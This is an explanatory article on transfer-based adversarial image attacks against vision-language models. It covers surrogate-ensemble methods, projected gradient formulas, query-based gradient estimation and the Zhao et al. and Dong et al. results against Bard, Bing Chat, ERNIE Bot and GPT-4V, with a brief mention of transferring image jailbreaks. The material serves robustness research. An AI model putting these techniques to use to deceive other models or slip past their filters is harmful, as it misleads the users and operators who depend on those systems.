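# Transfer-based adversarial image attacks on closed vision-language models such as Bard and GPT-4V

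## How an image made on one model can fool another

An adversarial image is a picture with small, deliberately computed pixel changes that make a model err. A photo of a castle still looks like a castle to a person, but the model describes something else. The most direct way to compute these changes uses the target model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies keep the weights of their commercial chatbots private, so an attacker computes the changes on an open model, whose weights are public, and then submits the image to the chatbot. If the image also fools the chatbot, it has transferred. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described this effect before chatbots accepted pictures. It studied image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, and noted that a single altered image often misleads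 classifiers that differ in design and training data.

In 2023 two groups applied the method to vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, steered open models towards descriptions they had chosen. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested altered images on four commercial systems: Google's chatbot Bard, which had only recently begun to accept images; Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine; ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese search company Baidu; and GPT-4V, OpenAI's GPT-4 with image input, which the group could use from October 2023. All four were closed, meaning outsiders could use them only through an app or a programming interface.

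### From pixels to words

A model receives a photograph as red, green and blue values between 0 and 255 for each pixel. A vision encoder turns these into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. A connecting part then converts the embedding into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the language model writes its answer from the converted image and the user's question. In the open models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, as Dong and colleagues note, the connecting part is a simple projection layer, which does little more than multiply the embedding by a table of learned weights. The language model never receives the pixels, so even a capable one depends on the encoder for its information about the image.

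Many developers of vision-language models use a ready-made image encoder, and the usual choice in 2023 was CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. OpenAI trained them on a large collection of captioned pictures, pulling the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other pictures' captions. As a result, according to *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025), images and texts with the same meaning score as similar, and CLIP can classify or retrieve images without further training for the task. The encoder already sorts pictures by roughly what a caption would say about them, which is most of the visual work a vision-language model needs. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker can download the same encoder that many open models contain. Outsiders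 generally do not know whether a commercial chatbot uses CLIP, a relative of it or its own encoder.

### Computing the changes

An attacker with white-box access has a model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how much a slight increase in each pixel value would raise or lower a chosen quantity. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A transfer attack uses white-box access to a surrogate model to compute an image meant to fool a victim model, to which the attacker needs only black-box access. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as that a castle is a sports car, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

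The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. Common budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, which allow changes of up to 8 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% and 6% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change every value in the image by the full amount.

The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, which Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, credit to Madry and colleagues (2017). The attacker first picks an objective, a number that rises as the attack comes closer to success. On a classifier it might be the error on the correct label; on a vision encoder, the similarity between the altered image's embedding and that of some other picture. The attacker then moves every pixel value a small step in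 the direction that raises the objective, and clips: any value that has strayed further than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the permitted range. Under a budget of 8, a value that began at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Then the attacker computes a fresh gradient and steps again. In symbols, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big),$$

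where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $L$ the objective and $\alpha$ the step size. (Since the procedure climbs, "ascent" would be the better name.)

### A toy example

The numbers here are an illustration, not a measurement. Take a model that consists of a single linear score. It multiplies each pixel value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the products; a positive total means "dog". An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows them raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change pushes the score up by a negligible 0.00003 or so. All of them together push it up by

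$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general formula for the shift in the score as $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values, $m$ is the average size of the weights and ε is the most any value can change. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.01, because its effects mostly cancel out.

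The same altered image might then be given to a second model, with weights just as large, that the attacker has never seen. If its weights matched the known ones in sign on exactly half of the values, the changes would cancel out here too. If they match on 55%, then 55% of the changes raise the new score and 45% lower it, leaving a net 10%, or a shift of about 0.47. This is a tenth of the direct effect but still nearly forty times the effect of random noise. It is enough to flip an image that the unseen model scored at −0.3 to "dog", but not one that it scored at −2. A direct attack would have flipped both. A transfer attack can therefore fail on most images and still work on a sizeable minority.

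Using several surrogates makes the attack more likely to work. Suppose that the signs of all the models are noisy copies of one common pattern, so that any two models agree on 55% of the values. If the attacker moves each value in the direction that matches the majority of three surrogates, the unseen model's score shifts by about 0.68, compared with 0.47 for one surrogate, because the majority vote tends to cancel the quirks of any single surrogate. As more surrogates are added, the shift levels off near 1.5, because the victim also has its own quirks, which can't be learned from any set of surrogates.

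### Transfer in real networks

Real networks are not linear, so a gradient computed at one point is only a rough guide to the next. Measurements still follow the same pattern. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a basic step-and-clip attack on the classifier ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images. The same images fooled seven other ordinary classifiers at rates ranging from 36.5% for VGG-16, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, to 7.5% for ViT, a transformer with a quite different design.

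A simpler attack in the same comparison took one large step instead of ten small ones. It did much worse on ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but better on all seven other classifiers. So the ten small steps had partly fitted the image to peculiarities of ResNet-50. Much of the research on transfer looks for ways to prevent this. One method in the survey by Gu and colleagues resizes and pads the image at random during the computation, so that the changes have to work under varying conditions. This improves transfer, though the attack succeeds slightly less often on the surrogate. A more elaborate method that Wang and colleagues tested, GRA, fooled the seven other classifiers at rates of 46.3% to 84.6%, while its success on ResNet-50 fell only to 97.5%.

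Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones because the second model has to give one particular wrong answer, not just any wrong answer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted images transferred easily between large classifiers, while targeted ones almost never kept their intended label. Targeted images kept their label more often when the researchers made each one to fool several surrogate models at once, known as an ensemble. Images made this way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier to which they had only black-box access. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives the general argument that an image that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool another.

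Attacking more surrogates at once does not always improve transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attacked one, three, five or seven classifiers at once and saw no improvement. But their ten classifiers differed only in the random numbers training started from, and images made on some of them already worked almost as well on the rest, so adding more such surrogates could help little. The toy calculation suggests the same, because a vote helps only when the voters make different mistakes.

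### Why models share weaknesses

In the toy example the 55% was simply an assumption. Researchers disagree about where such agreement comes from in real models.

Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that neural networks behave almost linearly, and that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this idea by comparing a deep network with a shallow, nearly linear one on altered images that both got wrong. The shallow network gave the same wrong answer as the deep one 84.6% of the time. A much less linear network did so 54.3% of the time. Linearity therefore explains many of the shared mistakes but, as the paper acknowledges, not all of them.

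In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one label to another. For networks that read handwritten digits, an adversarial change had to move an image an average distance of 1.64 to reach the surrogate's boundary, and the victim's boundary was only about 0.32 from the surrogate's, so an attack that goes slightly too far crosses both. They also built a variant of the digits on which adversarial images failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, which shows that two models can both be vulnerable without being fooled by the same images.

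Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that different models have close boundaries because of the data they learn from. In their account, ordinary image collections contain faint patterns that predict the label, but people do not notice these patterns and small pixel changes can reverse them. Any two models are likely to learn many of the same patterns. In their main experiment, they altered each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained only on this collection still did well on ordinary, unaltered test pictures, so the pixel changes must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged that other researchers had built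 adversarial images that do not work this way.

A newer explanation concerns how networks store concepts. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts therefore overlap, and an attacker can change one by acting on others that seem unrelated to it. The group trained toy networks on data whose statistics they controlled. When the data left the arrangement of concepts open, separately trained networks arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. These rates come only from the toy networks, but the group also showed that the overlaps in real image classifiers are similar from one training run to the next, and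 that attacks follow them.

The two accounts differ over what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern itself, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Under both accounts, models with similar training data should have similar weak points, so transfer alone does not show which is right. Stevinson and colleagues call transfer "incompletely understood".

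For an attacker, how closely the surrogate and victim models are related matters more than the theory. In a study of programs that detect faked images, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer depended more on the pairing of surrogate and victim than on either alone, and that shared pretraining was associated with higher transfer. It adds that a low transfer rate may reflect a poorly matched surrogate rather than a robust victim. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested versions of the vision-language model LLaVA that differed only in their vision encoder. Images made on the version with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 35.0 for attack success on that version, and at most 0.6 on three versions with encoders hardened against such attacks. Part of that gap is due to the hardened encoders' greater robustness,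 but images made on one hardened encoder transferred better to the other hardened ones, so similarity between encoders also matters.

Similar encoders may not be enough when the attacker wants to control the language model's exact words. Two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks, pictures that make a model comply with harmful requests, from one vision-language model to another. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that two networks can compute the same function with differently arranged internal numbers. A change to the input then harms both equally, but a change to one network's internal numbers typically has little effect when applied to the other. If the arrangements differ by a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the typical effect that carries over is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, or roughly 1% for 4,096 dimensions, and it is as likely to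 help the victim as to harm it. In their view, a picture acts on the language model more like a change to its internal numbers than like ordinary input, though one can object that pixels are ordinary input to the vision encoder. They found that image jailbreaks could transfer when the models' converted embeddings had closely matching geometry. Causing a misdescription is easier because the image only has to change the encoder's output, which the victim's language model then describes in its own words.

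## Zhao et al. (2023): steering open models towards a chosen description

Zhao et al. developed a targeted attack, which aims to make a model describe an image in words the attacker chose beforehand. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4's image input, so they tested no closed models and instead treated six open ones as black boxes: BLIP, BLIP-2, UniDiffuser, Img2Prompt, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which have between 224 million and 14.1 billion parameters. Later studies call the method AttackVLM and test it on commercial models.

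### Three objectives

The method has three objectives. In each, the altered image $x_{adv}$ stays within ε of the clean image $x_{cle}$, and the attacker tries to bring something closer to the target text $c_{tar}$. In MF-it ("matching features", image to text) that something is the image itself. With $f$ for the surrogate's image encoder and $g$ for its text encoder, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|x_{cle}-x_{adv}\|_\infty\le\epsilon} f(x_{adv})^\top g(c_{tar}).$$

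The inner product of two embeddings is large when they point the same way, so the attack maximizes it to move the image's embedding towards the sentence's.

MF-ii (image to image) replaces the sentence with a picture of it. A text-to-image generator $h$ draws the target text, and the attacker matches the altered image to the drawing:

$$\max_{\|x_{cle}-x_{adv}\|_\infty\le\epsilon} f(x_{adv})^\top f(h(c_{tar})).$$

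Both of these are pure transfer attacks and need nothing from the victim. MF-tt (text to text) is a query-based attack, which submits variants of the image to the victim and reads the answers. If $p(x; c_{in})$ is the victim's answer to image $x$ and question $c_{in}$, the attacker maximises

$$S(x_{adv}) = g(p(x_{adv}; c_{in}))^\top g(c_{tar}),$$

the similarity between that answer and the target text, under the same limit on pixel changes.

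Without the victim's weights the attacker can't compute the gradient of $S$, but can estimate it by adding a faint random pattern to the image, asking again, and checking whether the new answer is closer to the target:

$$\nabla S(x_{adv}) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[S(x_{adv}+\sigma\delta_n)-S(x_{adv})\big]\,\delta_n.$$

Here $\delta_n$ is the $n$-th random pattern, $\sigma$ its strength and $N$ the number of patterns. The image moves towards patterns that improved the answer and away from those that worsened it. If the victim model answers a variant in exactly the same words as before, the bracket is zero and that query gives the attacker no information.

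The estimate is crude because 100 random patterns cover few of the possible directions in an image of 150,528 values. Even for a perfectly smooth score, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would typically be about $\sqrt{100/150{,}528} \approx 0.026$, where 1 is a perfect match. A good starting point therefore helps, and the group started MF-tt from an image that MF-ii had already altered.

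### The set-up and the score

The clean images came from the validation set of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each one, the group drew a random caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, so the target was usually unrelated to the photograph. They generated the target images from these captions with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The budget ε was 8. MF-it and MF-ii ran for 100 steps of projected gradient descent. MF-tt ran for 8 steps with 100 queries per gradient estimate, or roughly 800 queries per image. The group usually asked the victim model, "what is the content of this image?"

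Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by embedding it and the target text with five CLIP text encoders, measuring the similarity of the two embeddings under each encoder, and averaging the results. Answers to the unaltered photographs had no reason to resemble the target, but they still averaged between 0.388 and 0.461, depending on the model attacked. Only the rise above the score for unaltered photographs is therefore informative, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the attacks worked.

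Even the rise is hard to interpret. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Attack* that an increase from 40% to 45% could mean that the new answer is close to the target or only that it has drifted from the original. They instead had a language model give each answer 1 point if it matched the target, 0.5 if it matched neither the target nor the original description, and 0 if it still matched the original. Their success rate is the average of these points.

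CLIP score and success rate were only loosely related in the paper's results. MF-it on UniDiffuser and MF-ii on SmallCap, a small captioning model, had almost the same CLIP scores (65.6 and 65.8 on a scale of 0 to 100), but their success rates were 80.2% and 47.1%. On ViECap, another captioning model, MF-it had a higher CLIP score than MF-ii (77.0 against 75.4) but a lower success rate (69.3% against 76.6%).

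The CLIP score also gives MF-tt an unfair advantage, because that attack directly maximises the similarity between the victim's answer and the target text, which is nearly what the score measures. Averaging over five encoders reduces this advantage but can't remove it.

### Transfer alone, and transfer followed by queries

These are the average CLIP scores that Zhao and colleagues reported:

| Victim | Clean image | MF-it | MF-ii | MF-ii, then MF-tt |
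|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Transfer alone, with MF-ii, raised the scores of LLaVA and Img2Prompt by only 0.012 and 0.015. Querying the victim and using its answers then added 0.142 and 0.315, more than 90% of the total gain on each model. On BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the two stages contributed about equally.

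Transfer accounted for most of the attack's effect only on BLIP and UniDiffuser, and both were related to the surrogates, the models on which the group computed adversarial images. BLIP was itself a surrogate, along with CLIP and an older model called ALBEF, and UniDiffuser contains a CLIP encoder. An attacker facing a commercial chatbot can't count on such a relationship, so the results for LLaVA and Img2Prompt are probably the better guide to what MF-ii achieves against an unfamiliar system.

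The tests by Xie and colleagues are consistent with this. MF-ii had a success rate of 90.0% on UniDiffuser and 2.6% on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Much of that 2.6% seems to come from half points for answers that departed from the original description without matching the target. Only 4.7% of LLaVA's answers departed from the original at all, so an average of 2.6% implies that only about 0.5% matched the target.

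Xie and colleagues conclude that larger models are less susceptible. The 2023 scores don't fit that very well. MF-ii changed the score of MiniGPT-4, the largest of the six models, about seven times as much as that of Img2Prompt, which has roughly an eighth of the parameters. How the victim model processes the image probably matters more than the model's size.

Querying the victim model with several hundred near-identical images from one account is slow and easy to notice. Xie and colleagues remark that some researchers call query-based attacks "grey-box" because the attacker learns something from the model.

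### Why matching the text transferred worse

On CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the surrogates, MF-it raised the similarity between the altered image and the target text to 0.570, while MF-ii raised it to only 0.302. Yet MF-ii transferred better to all six victim models. Zhao and colleagues called this surprising and inferred that MF-it overfits because directly optimising the match between image and text exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models lack.

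The contrast between the surrogate scores is less striking than it looks, because they measure exactly what MF-it maximises. MF-ii aims at a generated target picture, which itself scored only 0.313 against the target text, so MF-ii's score of 0.302 is about as high as a proper illustration of the text would get. MF-it produced an embedding that matches the text much better than the target picture does.

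If overfitting to the surrogate is the cause, MF-it should still work on a victim that contains the surrogate, as UniDiffuser does. According to *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (2023), which introduced UniDiffuser, its image encoder combines CLIP ViT-B/32, which helps the model understand the picture when it writes text, with a part that preserves the detail needed to redraw the picture. MF-it scored 0.656 on UniDiffuser and no more than 0.483 on any other victim, which is consistent with the overfitting explanation.

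But MF-ii still did better on UniDiffuser, scoring 0.700, and overfitting to the encoder can't easily explain that because UniDiffuser uses the same encoder as the surrogate. UniDiffuser learned from the embeddings of ordinary pictures, so it may perform poorly on an embedding that no ordinary picture would produce. The same problem could hurt MF-it on the other victims too. Tracking the victim's score through the 100 steps would test for overfitting more directly. If there is overfitting, the victim's score should rise and then fall while the surrogate's score keeps climbing.

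The MF-it scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals under all five text encoders. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The widest gap between MF-it and MF-ii, on BLIP, is calculated from one of these rows.

### From the encoder to the whole model

The weak result on LLaVA is puzzling because LLaVA's vision encoder is itself a CLIP model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. An image computed on one encoder can fail to fool a complete vision-language model at either of two steps. It may not change the output of the victim's encoder, or that change may not carry through the part connecting it to the language model, and the language model itself, to alter the answer.

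Their experiments test untargeted attacks, which succeed when a judging model no longer classifies the answer as a description of the clean image. When the group computed adversarial images on CLIP ViT-L/14, the large encoder that LLaVA itself uses, their best attack succeeded on 55.4% of captions. The rate fell to 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 as surrogate, 34.2% with SigLIP, a separately trained encoder of the same general kind, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which is trained on images without captions. The smaller encoder thus did only slightly better than SigLIP, despite belonging to the CLIP family. Xie and colleagues had also used CLIP ViT-B/16, so their near-zero rates on LLaVA come from a surrogate that doesn't match LLaVA's encoder and from a harder, targeted goal.

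Even a perfect match of encoders leaves the rest of the model to get through. OpenFlamingo, another open model, also uses CLIP ViT-L/14, and the same attack succeeded on 99.8% of its captions, against LLaVA's 55.4%. (OpenFlamingo is a weak model that makes many mistakes on clean images as well, which may account for some of the gap.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to differences in which parts of an image each model relies on. They divided images into patches, ranked the patches by importance to each model, and compared the top 20%. The overlap, measured as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.112 for LLaVA and its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. Two random choices of 20% would overlap by about 0.111 (0.04/0.36), so the encoder's ranking was almost no help in predicting which patches LLaVA relied on to write its answer. A different map,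 showing which patches make CLIP match the image to its caption, overlapped somewhat more with LLaVA's, at 0.223. Hiding the patches this map highlighted also removed more of the important words from the captions than hiding random patches did.

Attacks that act mainly on an encoder's summary of the whole picture worked poorly on these models, and the group thinks this is probably because the language part uses the separate patches. MF-it and MF-ii both match a single embedding of the whole image, so they plausibly have the same weakness, in that the summary can move far towards the target while the patches LLaVA uses still show the original scene.

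The proposed remedy is to allocate more of the perturbation budget to the patches that matter to the caption. This raised the success rate on LLaVA from 48.8% to 55.4%, and on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model with its own encoder, from 31.2% to 39.0%. The comparison is not quite even, because this version of the attack limits the average change per pixel to 8, which lets the favoured regions change by more.

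Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, emphasize the vision encoder more. They worked mainly with white-box attacks, computed through the encoder and the language model together, and concluded that the damage passes chiefly through the encoder, whose output is already distorted when it reaches the language model. Strong random transformations of the altered image raised the performance of ordinary models from near zero to about the level of specially hardened ones. The two accounts are compatible because an attacker who computes the changes through the whole model, rather than only a surrogate encoder, can make sure that they survive the later steps.

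After a successful attack on MiniGPT-4, the false description could persist over several turns of conversation. Zhao and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that Img2Prompt used to answer a question. When the question was what a teddy bear was playing with in the middle of a road, the heat map highlighted the skateboard in the clean image and irrelevant background in the altered one. When the question was the target text, the heat map of the altered image resembled that of the target picture. They caution that such heat maps have known limitations. They also amplified the pixel changes tenfold and captioned them with UniDiffuser. The captions showed no trace of the target's meaning, so the changes are not a faint copy of the target picture.

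### Dividing the budget, and the limits of the test

Adding queries after transfer gave the highest scores, but the attacker also did more work and had more information. To separate the contributions, Zhao and colleagues split a total budget of 8 into $\epsilon_t$ for transfer and $\epsilon_q$ for queries, with $\epsilon_t + \epsilon_q = 8$. The splits ranged from transfer only to queries only. In another variant, transfer could use the full 8, and the queries then adjusted the image for 8 more steps within the same overall limit. Combining the two attacks worked better than using either alone. The victim in this experiment was UniDiffuser, where transfer is unusually strong, so the best split for a model like LLaVA could give much more of the budget to queries.

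A larger perturbation budget does not obviously make up for weak transfer. Zhao and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 64 on UniDiffuser and found that the image got visibly worse while the steering effect levelled off. When Xie and colleagues raised the budget of their own attack from 8 to 32, its CLIP score on LLaVA-7B rose only from 48.7 to 49.3. A larger budget seems to help more when the attacker only wants to spoil the description, not dictate a new one. Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate of their untargeted attack on LLaVA to 66% by doubling the budget to 16.

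All of these images reached the models as digital files. Zhao and colleagues state this as a limitation, because a robot or self-driving car gets its images from a camera, and the pixel changes would have to survive printing, lighting and distance. This matters less for chatbots, since users upload files, but a service may compress or resize a file before the model receives it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on eight models, JPEG compression alone cut the average success rate of their attack from 43% to 29%.

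## Dong et al. (2023): testing Bard, Bing Chat, ERNIE Bot and GPT-4V

Dong and colleagues relied on transfer alone to attack four commercial chatbots whose encoders, language models and filters they did not know. These were harder targets than those of Zhao and colleagues, but the goal was easier because any wrong description counted as a success.

### Two objectives

The first objective, the image embedding attack, pushes the embedding of the altered image $x$ as far as possible from that of the natural image $x_{nat}$. With $f_1, \dots, f_N$ for the surrogate encoders, the attacker solves

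$$\max_{\|x-x_{nat}\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f_i(x)-f_i(x_{nat})\|_2^2.$$

This attack is untargeted, so the direction in which the embedding moves doesn't matter.

The second objective, the text description attack, works through complete vision-language models and tries to make them produce a chosen sentence with the words $y_1, \dots, y_L$:

$$\max_{\|x-x_{nat}\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_i(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}).$$

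Here $p_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ assigns to the next word, given the image, the question $c$ and the words so far. If the sentence were "a cat on a sofa", the attacker would raise the probability of "cat" after "a", of "on" after "a cat", and so on, in all the surrogates at once.

The attack uses a target sentence because a picture has many correct descriptions, and if the attacker only makes one of them less likely, the model can give another. But Dong et al. counted any misidentification as a success, whether or not the chatbot produced the target sentence.

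### Looking for weaknesses that all surrogates share

For both objectives the group used SSA-CWA, which combines two methods from research on image classifiers.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the first, the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*. It treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry the outlines to fine ones that carry detail. Different classifiers tend to rely on the same regions of an image but on different frequencies within them. SSA adds a little noise to the image, multiplies the strength of each wave pattern by a random factor near 1, turns the result back into pixels and computes the gradient. It does this several times per round and averages the gradients. Each altered copy acts roughly like a slightly different surrogate, so one model can partly substitute for several.

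SSA also helps the image embedding attack get started. At the unaltered image, the distance between the two embeddings and its gradient are both zero, so plain gradient descent has no direction to move in. SSA avoids this because its reworked copies already differ from the original.

The second method, the common weakness attack (CWA), comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. (All six of them also worked on the Bard study.) For each model $i$, let $p_i$ be the nearest image on which the attack works as well as it can. On another image $x$, the attack falls short of that by roughly $\tfrac12(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)$, where the matrix $H_i$ describes how steeply the result worsens around $p_i$. If steepness and distance are uncorrelated, which the paper assumes, the average over all models has an upper bound:

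$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\|H_i\|_F\cdot\mathbb{E}\|x-p_i\|_2^2.$$

An image should therefore transfer well if small changes to it barely affect the result and it lies close to the best point of every surrogate. Chen and colleagues call such an image a common weakness.

In each round, CWA first takes a small step that weakens the attack, then looks for improvements from there. An image on a narrow peak would lose a lot from such a step, so this favours broad plateaus, where a somewhat different model probably gives a similar result. CWA then takes a small step on each surrogate in turn and uses the total movement as a single update, which favours directions that help on all of them. In tests on classifiers, CWA raised the average cosine between the gradients of surrogates and unseen models from 0.024 to 0.032. Both numbers are small, but two random directions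 in an image of 150,528 values would typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

### The test

The group drew 100 images at random from NIPS17, a dataset of 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual limit in Zhao's study, and SSA-CWA ran for 500 rounds. The image embedding attack used the image classifier ViT-B/16, CLIP, and the vision encoder of BLIP-2 as surrogates. The text description attack used BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4.

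The group asked the chatbots to "Describe this image". An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, not if it invented details or got the number of objects, colours or background wrong. Bard described a stone castle as two men, and GPT-4V described a group of antelopes as hands. Images that fooled Bard with this question also fooled it when the group reworded the question, though the paper gives no rate for this.

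Dong et al. tested Bard from 10 to 15 September 2023. They then gave the images from the image embedding attack to Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot, and on 13 October to GPT-4V. *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (2023) had already reported that Bard failed on adversarial samples, but showed only a handful.

The tested version of Bard dated from 13 July, when Google added image input. Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) explained in *Bard's latest update* that this feature brought the capabilities of Google Lens, Google's visual search tool, to Bard. Bard therefore had several components, and a failure could have started in any of them.

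These are the results of the image embedding attack. The 95% intervals are calculated from the sample size.

| Chatbot | Clean images: misidentified / refused | Altered images: misidentified (95% interval) | Altered images: refused | Altered images: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% / 1% | 22% (15–31%) | 5% | 73% |
| Bing Chat | 2% / 1% | 26% (18–35%) | 30% | 44% |
| GPT-4V | 0% / 0% | 45% (36–55%) | 0% | 55% |
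| ERNIE Bot | 4% / 0% | 86% (78–91%) | 0% | 14% |

The chatbots rarely failed on clean images, so the pixel changes caused almost all of the errors.

The text description attack fooled Bard on only 10% of the images, and Bard refused 1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders are similar to each other while language models differ widely, and that a commercial chatbot probably has a much larger language model than the open surrogates. An image fitted to the surrogates' language models would then lose much of its effect on Bard.

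The choice of surrogates could also explain part of the gap. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both reuse BLIP-2's vision components, so the text description attack used effectively one encoder, while the image embedding attack used three. A fair comparison would use the same encoders for both. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 100 images per attack, the 95% interval for the 12-point difference runs from about 2 to 22 points. Li, Zhao and colleagues later reported in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that targeted transfer attacks often fail on commercial models.

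### Was Bard the most robust?

Dong and colleagues concluded that Bard was the most robust of the four chatbots and ERNIE Bot the least, and the technology news site The Decoder repeated the ranking. ERNIE Bot is clearly last by any measure, but Bard's first place is less certain because the intervals around its success rate and Bing Chat's overlap almost entirely.

All four chatbots received the same images, so comparing results image by image would be more precise than comparing two percentages. Even that comparison could not settle whether Bing Chat is more vulnerable than Bard. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if Bing Chat had failed on all 22 images that fooled Bard and on four others, but four disagreements would all fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

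The case for Bard is stronger if refusals count against a chatbot. Bard neither misidentified nor refused 73% of the images, compared with 55% for GPT-4V and 44% for Bing Chat, and the gap between Bard and Bing Chat is far too large to be chance. Counting refusals also reverses the order of the other two. The attacks succeeded less often against Bing Chat than against GPT-4V, but GPT-4V gave an acceptable answer more often, though that 11-point difference could be chance. Excluding refused images, Bard misidentified 23% and Bing Chat 37%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

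The right count depends on the attacker's goal. A person who asks Bing Chat about a picture and gets a refusal loses a little time but isn't misled. But a refusal is enough for an attacker who wants to stop an automatic service from reading a picture.

According to Dong and colleagues, Bing Chat refused some images because it found noise in them. It refused only 1% of clean images, so its refusals in effect detected almost a third of the attacks. Bard's few refusals came instead from filters meant for other purposes, which wrongly rejected some of the altered images.

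Dong and colleagues say GPT-4V's attack success rate was high because it gave vague descriptions of altered images where Bing Chat refused. Such descriptions fit poorly with their own criterion for a successful attack. A chatbot that describes a snail as "a blurred, textured shape" has failed to identify the main object but hasn't mistaken it for anything else. The paper doesn't report how many of the 45 successes against GPT-4V were of this kind. If 23 were, GPT-4V made no more outright misidentifications than Bard.

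Bard may have given vague answers too. In an earlier test, Chen and colleagues attacked Bard using the same three kinds of encoder and the same perturbation budget, but only ten rounds. They recorded 12% misdescription, 4% refusal and 27% "blindness", which their paper illustrates with an example but does not define. It presumably covers answers in which Bard missed the object without naming another. If Dong and colleagues counted such answers as failed attacks on Bard but successful attacks on GPT-4V, the two success rates are not comparable, and some of Bard's 73% were not correct descriptions.

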